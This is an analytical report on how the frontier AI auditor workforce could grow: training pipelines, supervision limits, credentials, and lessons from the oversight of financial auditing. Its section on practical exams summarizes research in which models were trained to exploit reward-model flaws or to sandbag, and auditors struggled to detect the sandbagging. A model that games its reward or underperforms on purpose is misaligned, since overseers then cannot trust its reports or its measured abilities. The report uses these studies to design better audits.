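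Auditors also need the skills to secure their own systems. Ottenheimer (2026) reports in *METR DFIR Role* that METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Someone used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in charges over three weeks before anyone noticed, and a flaw in a public website exposed unpublished evaluation data. Ottenheimer is a harsh critic of METR, but these incidents would worry any developer about to share its secrets with an auditor. An evaluator that hires people only for their skill at testing models may struggle to get the access it needs.

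### Where new auditors could come from

Academics are an obvious source of auditors. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, recommends training more students in subjects such as applied statistics, machine learning and engineering for this work. Researchers from these fields can design an experiment and tell when a sample is too small, but they usually know less about how a large company builds software or makes decisions.

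MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what candidates lack. For technical jobs, they mentioned the ability to navigate a large codebase and "research taste", or knowing without constant guidance which questions are worth pursuing. For governance jobs, the main gap was direct experience of government. The findings are one interviewer's synthesis, not a measurement, and few of the interviews covered governance.

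Former AI company staff need the least technical training. An engineer who has run a developer's test environments knows which logs matter and which shortcuts people take under pressure. That engineer might need only a few weeks of training in audit methods, though nobody seems to have tested this.

There aren't many of these people, however. Anthropic told NTIA that talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, which reduced the capacity for independent evaluation. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Hiring 50 of them as auditors would noticeably weaken the teams that are supposed to prevent problems.

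Independence rules could also delay when auditors start work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A one-year rule could stop an engineer who had left OpenAI from auditing OpenAI or, if worded more broadly, any developer. NTIA warned that demand for qualified and strictly independent people could exceed the supply.

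Security testers are used to attacking systems their owners believe are safe. A good tester could examine the network around a test environment almost immediately, but would need to learn how models behave before judging whether a model had tried to escape. There are now several courses for this group. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an AI Security Bootcamp that starts in San Francisco in January 2027 and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Neither has a public record of how long its students take to become useful to an evaluator.

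Accountants and certification auditors are by far the largest pool of potential AI auditors. They know how to sample records, interview staff and hold to a finding when the client objects. They could probably learn within months to check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, since much of that work resembles what they already do. Few program or run experiments, so they would take longer than a machine-learning graduate to learn to test models.

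For audits of biological and other hazards, it is probably quicker to teach a subject expert about AI than to teach an AI researcher a subject like virology. MATS launched a biosecurity track in autumn 2026 that accepts technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. The first cohort was due to finish on December 4, so nobody yet knows what jobs its members will take.

### Fellowships and courses

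Most people entering AI safety research start with a short course or a fellowship. The cleverhack map covers many of these programs. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a fellowship run by a developer, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes a route into policy.

| Route | Length | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Engineers who know Python and some mathematics |
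| MATS Fellowship | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Technical researchers and policy specialists |
| GovAI DC Summer Fellowship | 3 months | People entering US AI policy |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Small teams taking a research project to publication |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | People moving into AI safety full-time |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 6 months | Researchers and engineers from outside OpenAI |
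| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Senior researchers with their own research plans |

AI safety fellowships have far more applicants than places. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 fellowship at MATS, which offered places to about 120, or 5.5%. The cleverhack map cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. Despite these low rates, AI safety fellowships together will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

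MATS is also growing quickly. Its call for summer applications reported 446 fellows trained by early 2026, and its *We build the field of AI safety* reported more than 700 late that year. If both figures count the same thing, MATS added over half as many fellows in one year as in the previous four. It now runs three cohorts a year.

It is much harder to find out how many graduates become auditors. MATS says that 79% of its alumni work in AI safety and security and that 10% have founded an organisation in the field. Those organisations include Apollo Research, one of the main evaluators. But "safety and security" includes jobs at developers, and the fellowship frequently leads to such jobs, according to the cleverhack map. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni doesn't resolve this, because its categories for safety organisations and frontier labs overlap. MATS also warns that engaged and successful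 alumni were more likely to reply.

In the survey, 32 alumni said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, while 30 cited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. So MATS partly works by helping employers identify people who were already good. Doubling the number of places might therefore produce less than twice as much new skill.

Few of these programmes teach auditing itself. The closest is a fellowship stream described in MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. The stream's sample projects include designing an oversight body for AI auditors and writing a regular report on the state of the field. These would mostly train people to write the rules for audits rather than carry them out.

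In March 2026, BABL AI, one of the firms that audited hiring tools in New York, launched a $3,000 bootcamp in AI testing and red-teaming, with a certification exam to follow. The bootcamp covers technical workflows and case studies, but like any public course, it can't easily offer practice inside an AI developer.

Trainees can get that experience inside an evaluator, but evaluators can take few of them. The people MATS interviewed said experienced staff are too busy to teach, so organisations mostly hire people who can already work alone. They also thought a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or only does well under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but wouldn't make the candidates more skilled.

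Based on these programmes, training an auditor would take roughly 14 to 23 months if there are no gaps. A MATS fellowship and its extension take about eight to 15 months. If a trainee then has to work on three engagements of eight to 12 weeks each before leading one, that adds between five and a half and eight months. This is consistent with Irwin's report that training may take longer than many people realise. On this estimate, someone who started in January 2027 would be ready in March 2028 at the earliest, about two months after the Illinois audit requirement begins.

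### How fast the workforce is growing

In September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21% a year, which would double the technical workforce in about 3.6 years.

That rate is approximate. The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and some staff at AI companies. It also uses each organisation's 2025 size for every earlier year, which overstates the early totals and understates growth. MATS now puts the worldwide total at "a few thousand", presumably using a broader definition.

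Only a small part of this workforce tests models for a living. Of the roughly 600 technical people, about 100 worked at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR grew from about 31 staff in that count to 35 by August 2026, or about 13% in just under a year. METR can't represent the whole field, but it is the best-known evaluator and badly wants to grow.

Demand seems to be rising much faster. LinkedIn's chief executive said that AI safety vacancies had risen 91% in 12 months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). Vacancies for AI forensic analysts, who reconstruct what an AI system did, rose 169%. LinkedIn defines AI safety broadly, and the jobs in the article include policy work on protecting children. Still, if auditors want to hire the same analysts as other employers, they will have to compete for them.

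### Pay and people who leave

METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in August and still couldn't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said it could raise the money it needed but was limited by a shortage of talent. She would ideally like a team many times larger. Ottenheimer reports that a month later METR advertised a cyberforensics job paying $402,048 to $578,583.

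Developers advertise some safety jobs at lower pay than this. InternetUA reports maximums of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team and $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules. But METR competes with more senior research jobs, and a nonprofit can't offer shares in an AI company. Anthropic also requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company, which makes moving to an evaluator expensive for its own staff. They might have to sell their shares or give up some they haven't yet received.

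The gap is wider for other employers. The AI Security Institute's top advertised salary of £145,000 is well under half METR's maximum, and MATS pays its senior residents between $155,000 and $285,000. A rich donor can help METR match a developer's salary, but a state agency or a small audit firm would have more trouble doing so.

People have moved both to and from AI developers. Barnes went from a developer to an evaluator. According to Bak-Coleman, Guidelight's co-founder, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI, a university and a charitable funder. At least three of the former fellows with testimonials on the MATS website now work at Anthropic, where they may do valuable safety work but can't audit their employer. These examples don't show how often people move, and evaluators don't seem to publish how many experienced people they lose each year.

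### How supervision limits growth

The interviews by MATS point to a simple limit. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the training falls, so the number of new auditors depends on how many experienced ones there are. For illustration, suppose that training takes *T* years. Each senior auditor takes *s* trainees, a share *p* of them qualify and stay, and a share *a* of the seniors leaves each year. Over one training period, the number of seniors grows by this factor:

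(1 − *a*)^*T* + *s* × *p*

The first term is the share of the original seniors who remain, and the second is the number of new auditors per original senior. Suppose ten seniors each take two trainees for two years. If 15% of the seniors leave each year, about seven remain at the end. If 70% of the 20 trainees qualify and stay, they add 14. The field then has about 21 auditors, 2.12 times the original number, which is growth of about 46% a year.

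If each senior instead has four trainees, and only 40% of them qualify and stay because they get less attention, the 40 trainees add 16 auditors. The field then ends with about 23, and annual growth rises only to about 52%. Training 20 more people adds only two more auditors. If fewer than 35% had qualified and stayed, the field would have ended up smaller than with 20 trainees.

| Assumptions | Seniors lost each year | Years of training | Trainees per senior | Share who qualify and stay | Growth factor | Growth a year |
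|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 2 | 2 | 70% | 2.12 | 46% |
| Twice as many trainees | 15% | 2 | 4 | 40% | 2.32 | 52% |
| More seniors leave | 25% | 2 | 2 | 70% | 1.96 | 40% |
| Fewer trainees stay | 15% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.72 | 31% |
| Longer training | 15% | 3 | 2 | 70% | 2.01 | 26% |
| Fewer trainees per senior | 15% | 2 | 1.2 | 70% | 1.56 | 25% |

The last row uses a real ratio from MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The formula then gives growth of 25% a year, close to the 21% measured for technical AI safety. The match may be a coincidence, since the other values are guesses and MATS mentors supervise fellows alongside their normal jobs. But it suggests that growth of 46% a year would be well above what the field has managed so far.

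Supervision also takes time that seniors could spend on audits, and the formula doesn't include this loss. Mentors in the MATS auditing stream meet one-to-one with each fellow for one to two hours a week. With four trainees, those meetings could fill a full working day each week, not counting time spent reading the trainees' work. If each trainee took 10% of a senior's time, ten seniors with two trainees each would lose the equivalent of two full-time auditors, and with four trainees each they would lose four. A field that trained as fast as possible could therefore complete fewer audits at first, just when the new rules take effect.

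Senior auditors don't have to do all the work of training new ones. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research managers as a substantial bottleneck and argues that people with experience in project management or coaching can do the job well without being great researchers. A manager can plan a trainee's work and notice when it stalls. AI tools might also save senior auditors some time. But an experienced auditor still has to decide whether the trainee's evidence supports the conclusion.

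Hiring experienced people avoids the limit. If the ten seniors in the starting case also recruited three engineers from developers during the two years, and all three qualified and stayed, the factor would rise from 2.12 to 2.42. Those three would add more than the 20 extra trainees did. The rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods therefore matter for growth, because they determine how many such people can work as auditors and how soon.

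The formula also doesn't measure how competent the people who qualify are. A senior auditor with four trainees and an audit due next month might approve someone who isn't ready. The share who qualify would then look good even as the quality of audits fell.

Evaluators could replace most of the assumed values with records they probably already have. They could publish how many experienced staff leave each year and where they go, and how long new staff take to lead their first engagement. Training programmes could track everyone who starts, including dropouts, for at least two years, and report separately how many join independent auditors and how many join developers. Comparing teams with different numbers of trainees per senior auditor would show how quickly results worsen as each senior auditor supervises more trainees.

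An evaluator could test trainees by giving them the files from a finished engagement and seeing whether they find the mistakes that experienced auditors found. A good test question would be whether they notice, as METR did, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

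## Whether credentials show that someone can audit

A senior auditor who has supervised a trainee for two years knows whether that person can lead an audit, but regulators, insurers and developers have to look for credentials instead. Several organisations sell credentials in AI auditing and governance, but candidates can earn the main ones without testing a frontier model. At best, these credentials show that someone knows audit method and AI governance, which are two of the seven skills an audit needs. Making them harder to earn might not help. When US states required accountants to study for longer, fewer people entered the profession, and those who did seem to have been no better.

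### Certificates for individuals

ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must already hold either its general certificate for information systems auditors, or an accounting or internal audit qualification and a role in IT audit or advice. Holders must complete ten hours of AI training a year.

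ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 90 questions, with 33% of the weight on AI governance and risk, 46% on AI operations and 21% on audit tools and techniques. Testing techniques are one of seven topics under operations, so if those topics count equally, about six questions concern testing. *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, from the training company Digicomp, describes the exam as multiple choice and 150 minutes long, which allows 100 seconds per question. A candidate can recognise the right description of a test in that time, but can't show that they could uncover a model's hidden abilities.

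In a brochure, ISACA also asks for "some technical experience with AI systems", but its list of certification requirements doesn't include this. In July 2025 ISACA opened the certificate to holders of six more accounting qualifications (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). That probably increased the supply of people who can check compliance, but it would have added few model testers.

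Other certificates cover ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* from PECB, a certification company, describes one with a $1,000 exam that people can sit without taking a course. The exam is open-book and multiple choice, with three options per question and a pass mark of 70%. Candidates can retake it as often as they like.

Passing PECB's exam earns only a provisional grade. A full lead auditor needs five years of work experience, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. One person working 40 hours a week would log slightly more than that on a single eight-week engagement. PECB also counts internal audits, so a candidate could spend all 300 hours auditing their own employer.

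PECB's sample questions are about a fictional AI company. One is how serious it is that some documents lack version numbers and approval dates, and another is whether the audit team should have given its conclusions in writing. A good auditor should know the answers, but someone who knew them might not be able to tell whether the company's models were safe.

The British standards body BSI lists seven days for its *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification*, while LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* takes five days and is meant for experienced auditors. GSDC, which also sells a certificate, advertises each step towards becoming an auditor as "achievable in weeks, not years" in its *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*. A week may well be enough for a working auditor to learn a new standard, but training someone to lead a frontier audit would probably take more than a year.

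The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a broader certificate in AI governance with no entry requirements. Its exam is also multiple choice, and the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

| Credential | Entry conditions | Study | Exam | Must the candidate test a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | An existing audit or accounting qualification | No set hours | 90 multiple-choice questions | No |
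| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Five years' work and 300 audit hours for PECB's full grade | Courses of 5–7 days, optional at PECB | Multiple choice and open-book at PECB | No |
| AI Governance Professional | None | At least 30 hours recommended | 100 multiple-choice questions | No |

Neither ISACA's nor PECB's guidance for candidates gives the number of certificate holders, so it is hard to tell how many people these routes have added. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that issuers competing for candidates may make their certificates cheaper and quicker to earn. They want policymakers to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. GSDC's advertising is consistent with this concern, though ISACA still requires an earlier qualification. A legal minimum would help only if it covered the right skills. A law requiring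 every auditor to hold one of these certificates would exclude evaluators who test models for a living but have never taken an audit exam.

### Accreditation for firms

An auditor's own certificate often matters less than the rules for the firm that sends them. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including those on technical competence and on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience. A binding annex covers the length of audits, which could make it harder for a firm to undercut its rivals by cutting a two-week audit to three days.

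BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it sets competence criteria for each role because the certification market is new. But criteria can leave a lot to the certification firm's judgement. A similar standard for information security auditors used to require four years of relevant work experience and now requires "sufficient" experience. Someone asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, whether six months or a year would be enough. A fixed minimum can exclude a talented young tester, but "sufficient" leaves the decision to a firm that earns more if it has more auditors. Even competent auditors are assessing management systems when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

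The package from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines SOC 2 with technical testing for certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The SOC 2 part may soon change because the AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

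AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of attempts to make an agent misbehave, but the auditors don't have to carry them out. When Schellman (2026) became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, it said that AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI says its role is to check governance, policies and operational controls. So a firm's AIUC-1 accreditation doesn't show that its staff could test an agent, let alone an unreleased frontier model. The audit does go beyond paperwork, since the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits.

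The way firms qualify is more promising. Sensiba's accreditation was provisional until it completed a witness audit, in which an assessor normally watches the firm audit a real client. Sensiba (2026) announced that it received full accreditation on November 4. Watching an auditor work gives much better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice exam, though the assessor has to be skilled enough to notice what the auditor misses.

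AIUC tests the agents, certifies them and sells insurance for them. If it bears some of the losses when certified agents fail, it has a good reason to test them properly. But it also gains from issuing more certificates.

### A tiered programme with specialties

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme designed for frontier audits. In the first tier, auditors would show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security, biosecurity or control (preventing a model that might misbehave from doing harm). Firms could qualify based on their accredited staff and quality management, and governments could require accredited firms for some contracts. Requirements would rise over time.

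Suppose a firm has to check a developer's claim that its test environments are sealed. It could send a lead auditor endorsed in information security, a colleague endorsed in control, and an unaccredited engineer who could analyse the logs but couldn't sign the report.

Letting people take limited roles before they qualify could greatly reduce the number of accredited auditors the field needs. If everyone had to be accredited, the field would need 96 accredited auditors, based on the earlier estimate for teams of 15 working eight weeks. If five accredited people could supervise the other ten on each team, it would need only 32. The risk is that a firm hires a few people with impressive reputations to sign reports and leaves the difficult judgements to people whose ability nobody has tested.

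Brundage and colleagues don't say how candidates for an endorsement would prove their competence. If the programme relied on degrees, course hours or years of experience, it would depend on the assumption that people who meet stricter entry requirements do better work. Accounting is a good test of that assumption.

### The 150-hour rule for accountants

Over several decades, starting with Florida in 1983, American states began to require 150 credit hours of study from anyone who wanted to become a certified public accountant (CPA). A bachelor's degree usually takes 120, so the rule added about a year of study, and in many states candidates could spend much of it on almost any subject.

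States adopted the rule at different times, so John Barrios compared those that had just adopted it with those that hadn't in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022). If fewer people entered accounting only in the adopting states, the rule is a more likely cause than something that affects every state, such as a boom in other careers. Barrios found that the rule cut the number of new candidates by about 15%, and that the profession lost strong candidates as well as weak ones.

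The remaining candidates were no better as accountants on the measures Barrios had. CPAs who qualified under the rule did no better in the labour market than other CPAs, left public accounting at similar rates, and wrote about as well. Careers are an imperfect measure of audit quality, since an accountant can win promotions without being good at finding errors in a client's books. The CPA exam was also in place throughout, so we can't infer from the study what would happen if a profession introduced its first entry test.

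Still, an extra year could plausibly drive away good people. Everyone has to complete it, whether or not they need it, and the most talented candidates often have the best alternatives. The effect would probably be stronger in frontier AI auditing than it was in accounting, because AI developers compete for the same people.

States have started to relax the 150-hour rule in response to a shortage of accountants. In January 2025 Ohio enacted a law that lets people qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam. Texas, Illinois and California passed similar laws later that year. These laws keep the exam but let people replace a year of study with a year of work. The AICPA, which had long supported the rule, added this route to the model law it publishes with the state boards of accountancy. It is too early to know whether these changes will affect the quality of accountants.

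### Medical schools after the Flexner report

American medicine raised its standards from a much lower starting point. The educator Abraham Flexner visited the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation and published his report in 1910. Many had hardly any laboratory equipment and admitted students who hadn't finished high school. Flexner wanted to keep only 31.

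The United States had 162 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 85 in 1920. The number of graduates fell from about 5,700 in 1904 to about 3,000 in 1920. Flexner's report was one cause, but schools had begun closing before it appeared. The American Medical Association was already inspecting schools, state licensing boards were becoming stricter, and many schools couldn't raise enough from fees to pay for proper laboratories.

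Black students lost the most. Five of the seven Black medical schools open in 1910 had closed by 1923, leaving only Howard and Meharry. Most other schools wouldn't admit Black students, so few could study elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the five closed schools could have trained about 35,000 more doctors by 2019. That figure assumes the schools would have survived and grown, but even a much smaller number would be a serious loss. Women also lost places as all but one women's medical college closed or began to admit men. Longer preparation and the end of evening classes made medicine harder to enter for people who had to work while they studied.

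The reforms may still have protected many patients from incompetent doctors. The number of graduates can't show this, but a study of midwife licensing in the same era suggests that entry rules can save lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson and colleagues compared places that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940 and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

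The results for midwives and accountants may differ because the two professions started with different levels of training. Many midwives had no formal training, and a licence could require basic practices, such as hygiene, that experts already knew how to teach. The accountants already had a degree and had to pass a hard exam. Some parts of a frontier audit resemble the midwives' case. An auditor who can't protect confidential files or trace a claim to its evidence shouldn't be doing the job, and a short exam could test for both skills. Requiring an extra degree would be a poor way to find people who can catch a deceptive model, and it would favour those who could afford one.

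### Practical exams with planted faults

Giving people something to audit is a more direct test of whether they can do it. Security testers already take exams like this. Candidates for a well-known certificate from the company OffSec get almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another 24 to write a report.

Researchers have tried something similar with AI models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, to try to raise its score. Four teams then had three days to investigate, knowing only that the model might have some worrying behaviour. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. An exam of this kind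 can measure access as much as skill, so every candidate should have the same access, and it should be similar to what auditors get in practice.

Some faults are so hard to detect, even for experts, that an exam on them would fail nearly everyone or pass people who guessed well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another try to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from models that weren't doing this.

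A practical exam also has to be long enough to separate skill from luck. Suppose an examiner prepares ten models, tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a fault in each, and asks candidates to say which ones are faulty. Candidates pass if they judge at least eight correctly. Someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of passing. Someone who judges each model correctly 85% of the time has an 82% chance, so nearly one in five such candidates would fail. With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, the guesser's chance falls to 2% and the skilled candidate's rises to 93%. But if each model takes a day, the longer exam lasts four working weeks.

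Examiners would also need new faults regularly, because candidates would share the old ones. Building them requires the same researchers evaluators are trying to hire. That might be acceptable for the few dozen people who sign reports, while everyone else takes a cheaper written exam. An exam with planted faults would also be fairer to people with unusual backgrounds, since a self-taught tester could pass without a degree or a former employer's reference.

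### Repeat audits and agreement between auditors

Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second team repeat an audit. This checks the work auditors did for a client, while an exam shows what they can do when they know someone is marking their work.

If an oversight body repeated one audit in eight, chosen at random, the field would have to do 12.5% more work. A firm that did two audits a year would have about a 23% chance of being checked in any one year and 55% over three years. Those odds might deter careless work if the penalty were losing accreditation. The body could save time by repeating only the most important tests.

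Repeating an audit is harder in AI than in accounting because models and safeguards change quickly. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model, logs and settings that the first team saw. Interviews are even harder to repeat because staff already know what the auditors will ask and may have compared answers. A second team could also reach a different conclusion for good reasons, so the oversight body would have to investigate a disagreement before punishing anyone.

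A cheaper option is to give several auditors the same finished file and compare their conclusions. Simple agreement can be misleading when most of a developer's claims are true. Suppose two auditors each judge 100 claims. Both accept 80 and both reject five. The first accepts eight that the second rejects, and the second accepts seven that the first rejects. They agree on 85% of the claims, which sounds good. But the first accepts 88 claims in all and the second 87, so they would agree on about 78% even if each had accepted that many at random:

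0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.78

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the auditors achieved. Here it is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Together the two auditors rejected 20 claims, but both rejected only five of them, so the developer's result would depend heavily on which auditor it hired.

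An examiner could look for mistakes that auditors share by planting a few false claims in the file they review. If nine out of ten auditors missed the same claim, the examiner would have found a gap in the profession's training. A repeat audit by any of those nine would not have revealed it.

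## How financial auditing coped with rapid growth

In 2002, Congress created an oversight body that inspects selected financial audits in the United States after they are finished. The same law gave auditors much more work, and a month later one of the five largest firms stopped auditing public companies. The profession therefore had to grow and accept inspection at the same time, as frontier AI auditors may soon have to. It managed, but the first round of new audits was expensive and often inefficient. The smallest companies never had to get the new audits, because regulators kept postponing the deadline until Congress exempted them.

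### More work and one fewer firm

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had collapsed years earlier. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, and more than 1,000 public companies had to find a new auditor.

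Most of Arthur Andersen's auditing expertise survived the firm's collapse, because many partners moved to the other large firms with their teams and clients. If a frontier AI evaluator closed, less of its expertise might stay in auditing, because its staff could easily go to developers instead.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, 2002. Under section 404, a company's managers must assess each year the controls that keep its financial reports accurate, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. For example, a control might stop the employee who approves payments from also adding new suppliers to the system. The White House accord calls for similar work from AI auditors.

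The new oversight body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), issued the detailed rules in March 2004 as Auditing Standard No. 2. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15 of that year, which gave audit firms about eight months to prepare.

Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. They spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year, including about $1.3 million in extra audit fees. Raghunandan and Rama studied 660 manufacturers and found that average audit fees rose by 86% in 2004. Audit hours probably rose by less, since auditors can charge more when they are in short supply. If hourly rates rose by 15%, for example, hours rose by about 62% (1.86 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.62).

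In November 2005 the PCAOB reported that firms had been short of staff with training and experience in testing controls. It also found that many auditors had wasted effort by running the control audit and the audit of the accounts as separate jobs, and by testing minor controls as thoroughly as important ones. The work still revealed at least one serious weakness at roughly one in six of the first companies audited.

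Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were due to have their first control audits for financial years ending from April 2005. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) postponed this several times, finally to June 2010, and in July 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Cost was a bigger reason than the shortage of auditors. But a firm that had trained staff in 2004 to audit small companies' controls would never have got that work, which is a good reason for AI audit firms to be wary of distant deadlines.

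For larger companies, the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, adopted in May 2007. It directed auditors to start from the risks of a serious error in the accounts and ignore controls that had little to do with those risks. Auditors could also rely more on work by the company's own staff. When the SEC later surveyed companies, average compliance costs had fallen by about 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of the drop probably came from practice, because costs had been falling before the change.

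This history supports both sides of the argument over AI standards. Auditors had a detailed standard from the start, and it made the shortage worse by requiring unnecessary work. But the PCAOB learned which work was unnecessary only by watching firms carry out three years of compulsory audits. A first standard for frontier AI audits will probably have similar faults, so it would be wise to set a date for rewriting it.

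### Building an inspectorate

The SEC appointed the first members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in October 2002. The first chair, William Webster, resigned within weeks over his role at a company accused of fraud. The board still required US audit firms to register by October 2003. It carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms that year and began full inspections in 2004. By the end of 2005 it had more than 400 staff.

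The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could grow quickly because there were many experienced auditors to hire and it could pay them well. Public companies provide most of its funding through a fee based on their market value, so audit firms don't fund their own inspectors. An AI equivalent, which several groups have proposed, would need far fewer people but would have few places to recruit them.

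Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the number of registered firms is a poor measure of audit capacity. Of the 1,444 registered firms in the board's 2025 annual report, 863 did no audits of the kinds it oversees, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). California's planned register of AI auditors could overstate the supply in the same way.

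The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read parts of the files and interview the people who did the work. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they put it in writing, the firm replies, and the problem may then go into a public report, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year, which gives it a strong reason to do so.

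The board can also fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. It kept these powers in 2025 but used them much less under new leadership, after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions that year, 27% fewer than in 2024. Of these, 33 concerned how firms had performed audits. The board finalised only five of those 33, and imposed less than 2% of the year's fines in such cases, after Williams left.

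Inspection can also be slow to stop a bad firm. BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, took on so many clients that by 2023 the PCAOB was inspecting it every year. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred it from auditing public companies, accusing it of "massive fraud" that affected more than 1,500 filings. The SEC said Borgers staff had copied old audit files, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. Few firms are that dishonest, but the case shows that a cheap, careless auditor can grow quickly despite inspections.

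### Deficiency rates since 2020

The board's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters gives the rates up to 2024. In *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, Jha (2026) reports a steep fall in the latest year and puts the final 2024 rate for all firms at 38%, one percentage point below the board's early estimate.

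| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four US firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

After twenty years of inspections, inspectors still faulted nearly half of the audits they examined in 2023. In 2025 the share they faulted ranged from 8% at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to 58% at foreign firms outside the global networks.

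These percentages don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the inspected audits aren't a representative sample and that results aren't necessarily comparable between years or firms.

Suppose a firm does 100 risky audits and 900 ordinary ones. If 40% of the risky audits and 5% of the ordinary ones are deficient, the firm's true deficiency rate is 8.5%. Inspectors who pick 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones should find about 21 deficient audits out of 64, or 32%. If they pick 20 risky ones and 44 ordinary ones the next year, they should find about ten, or 16%. The published rate would halve without any change in the firm's work.

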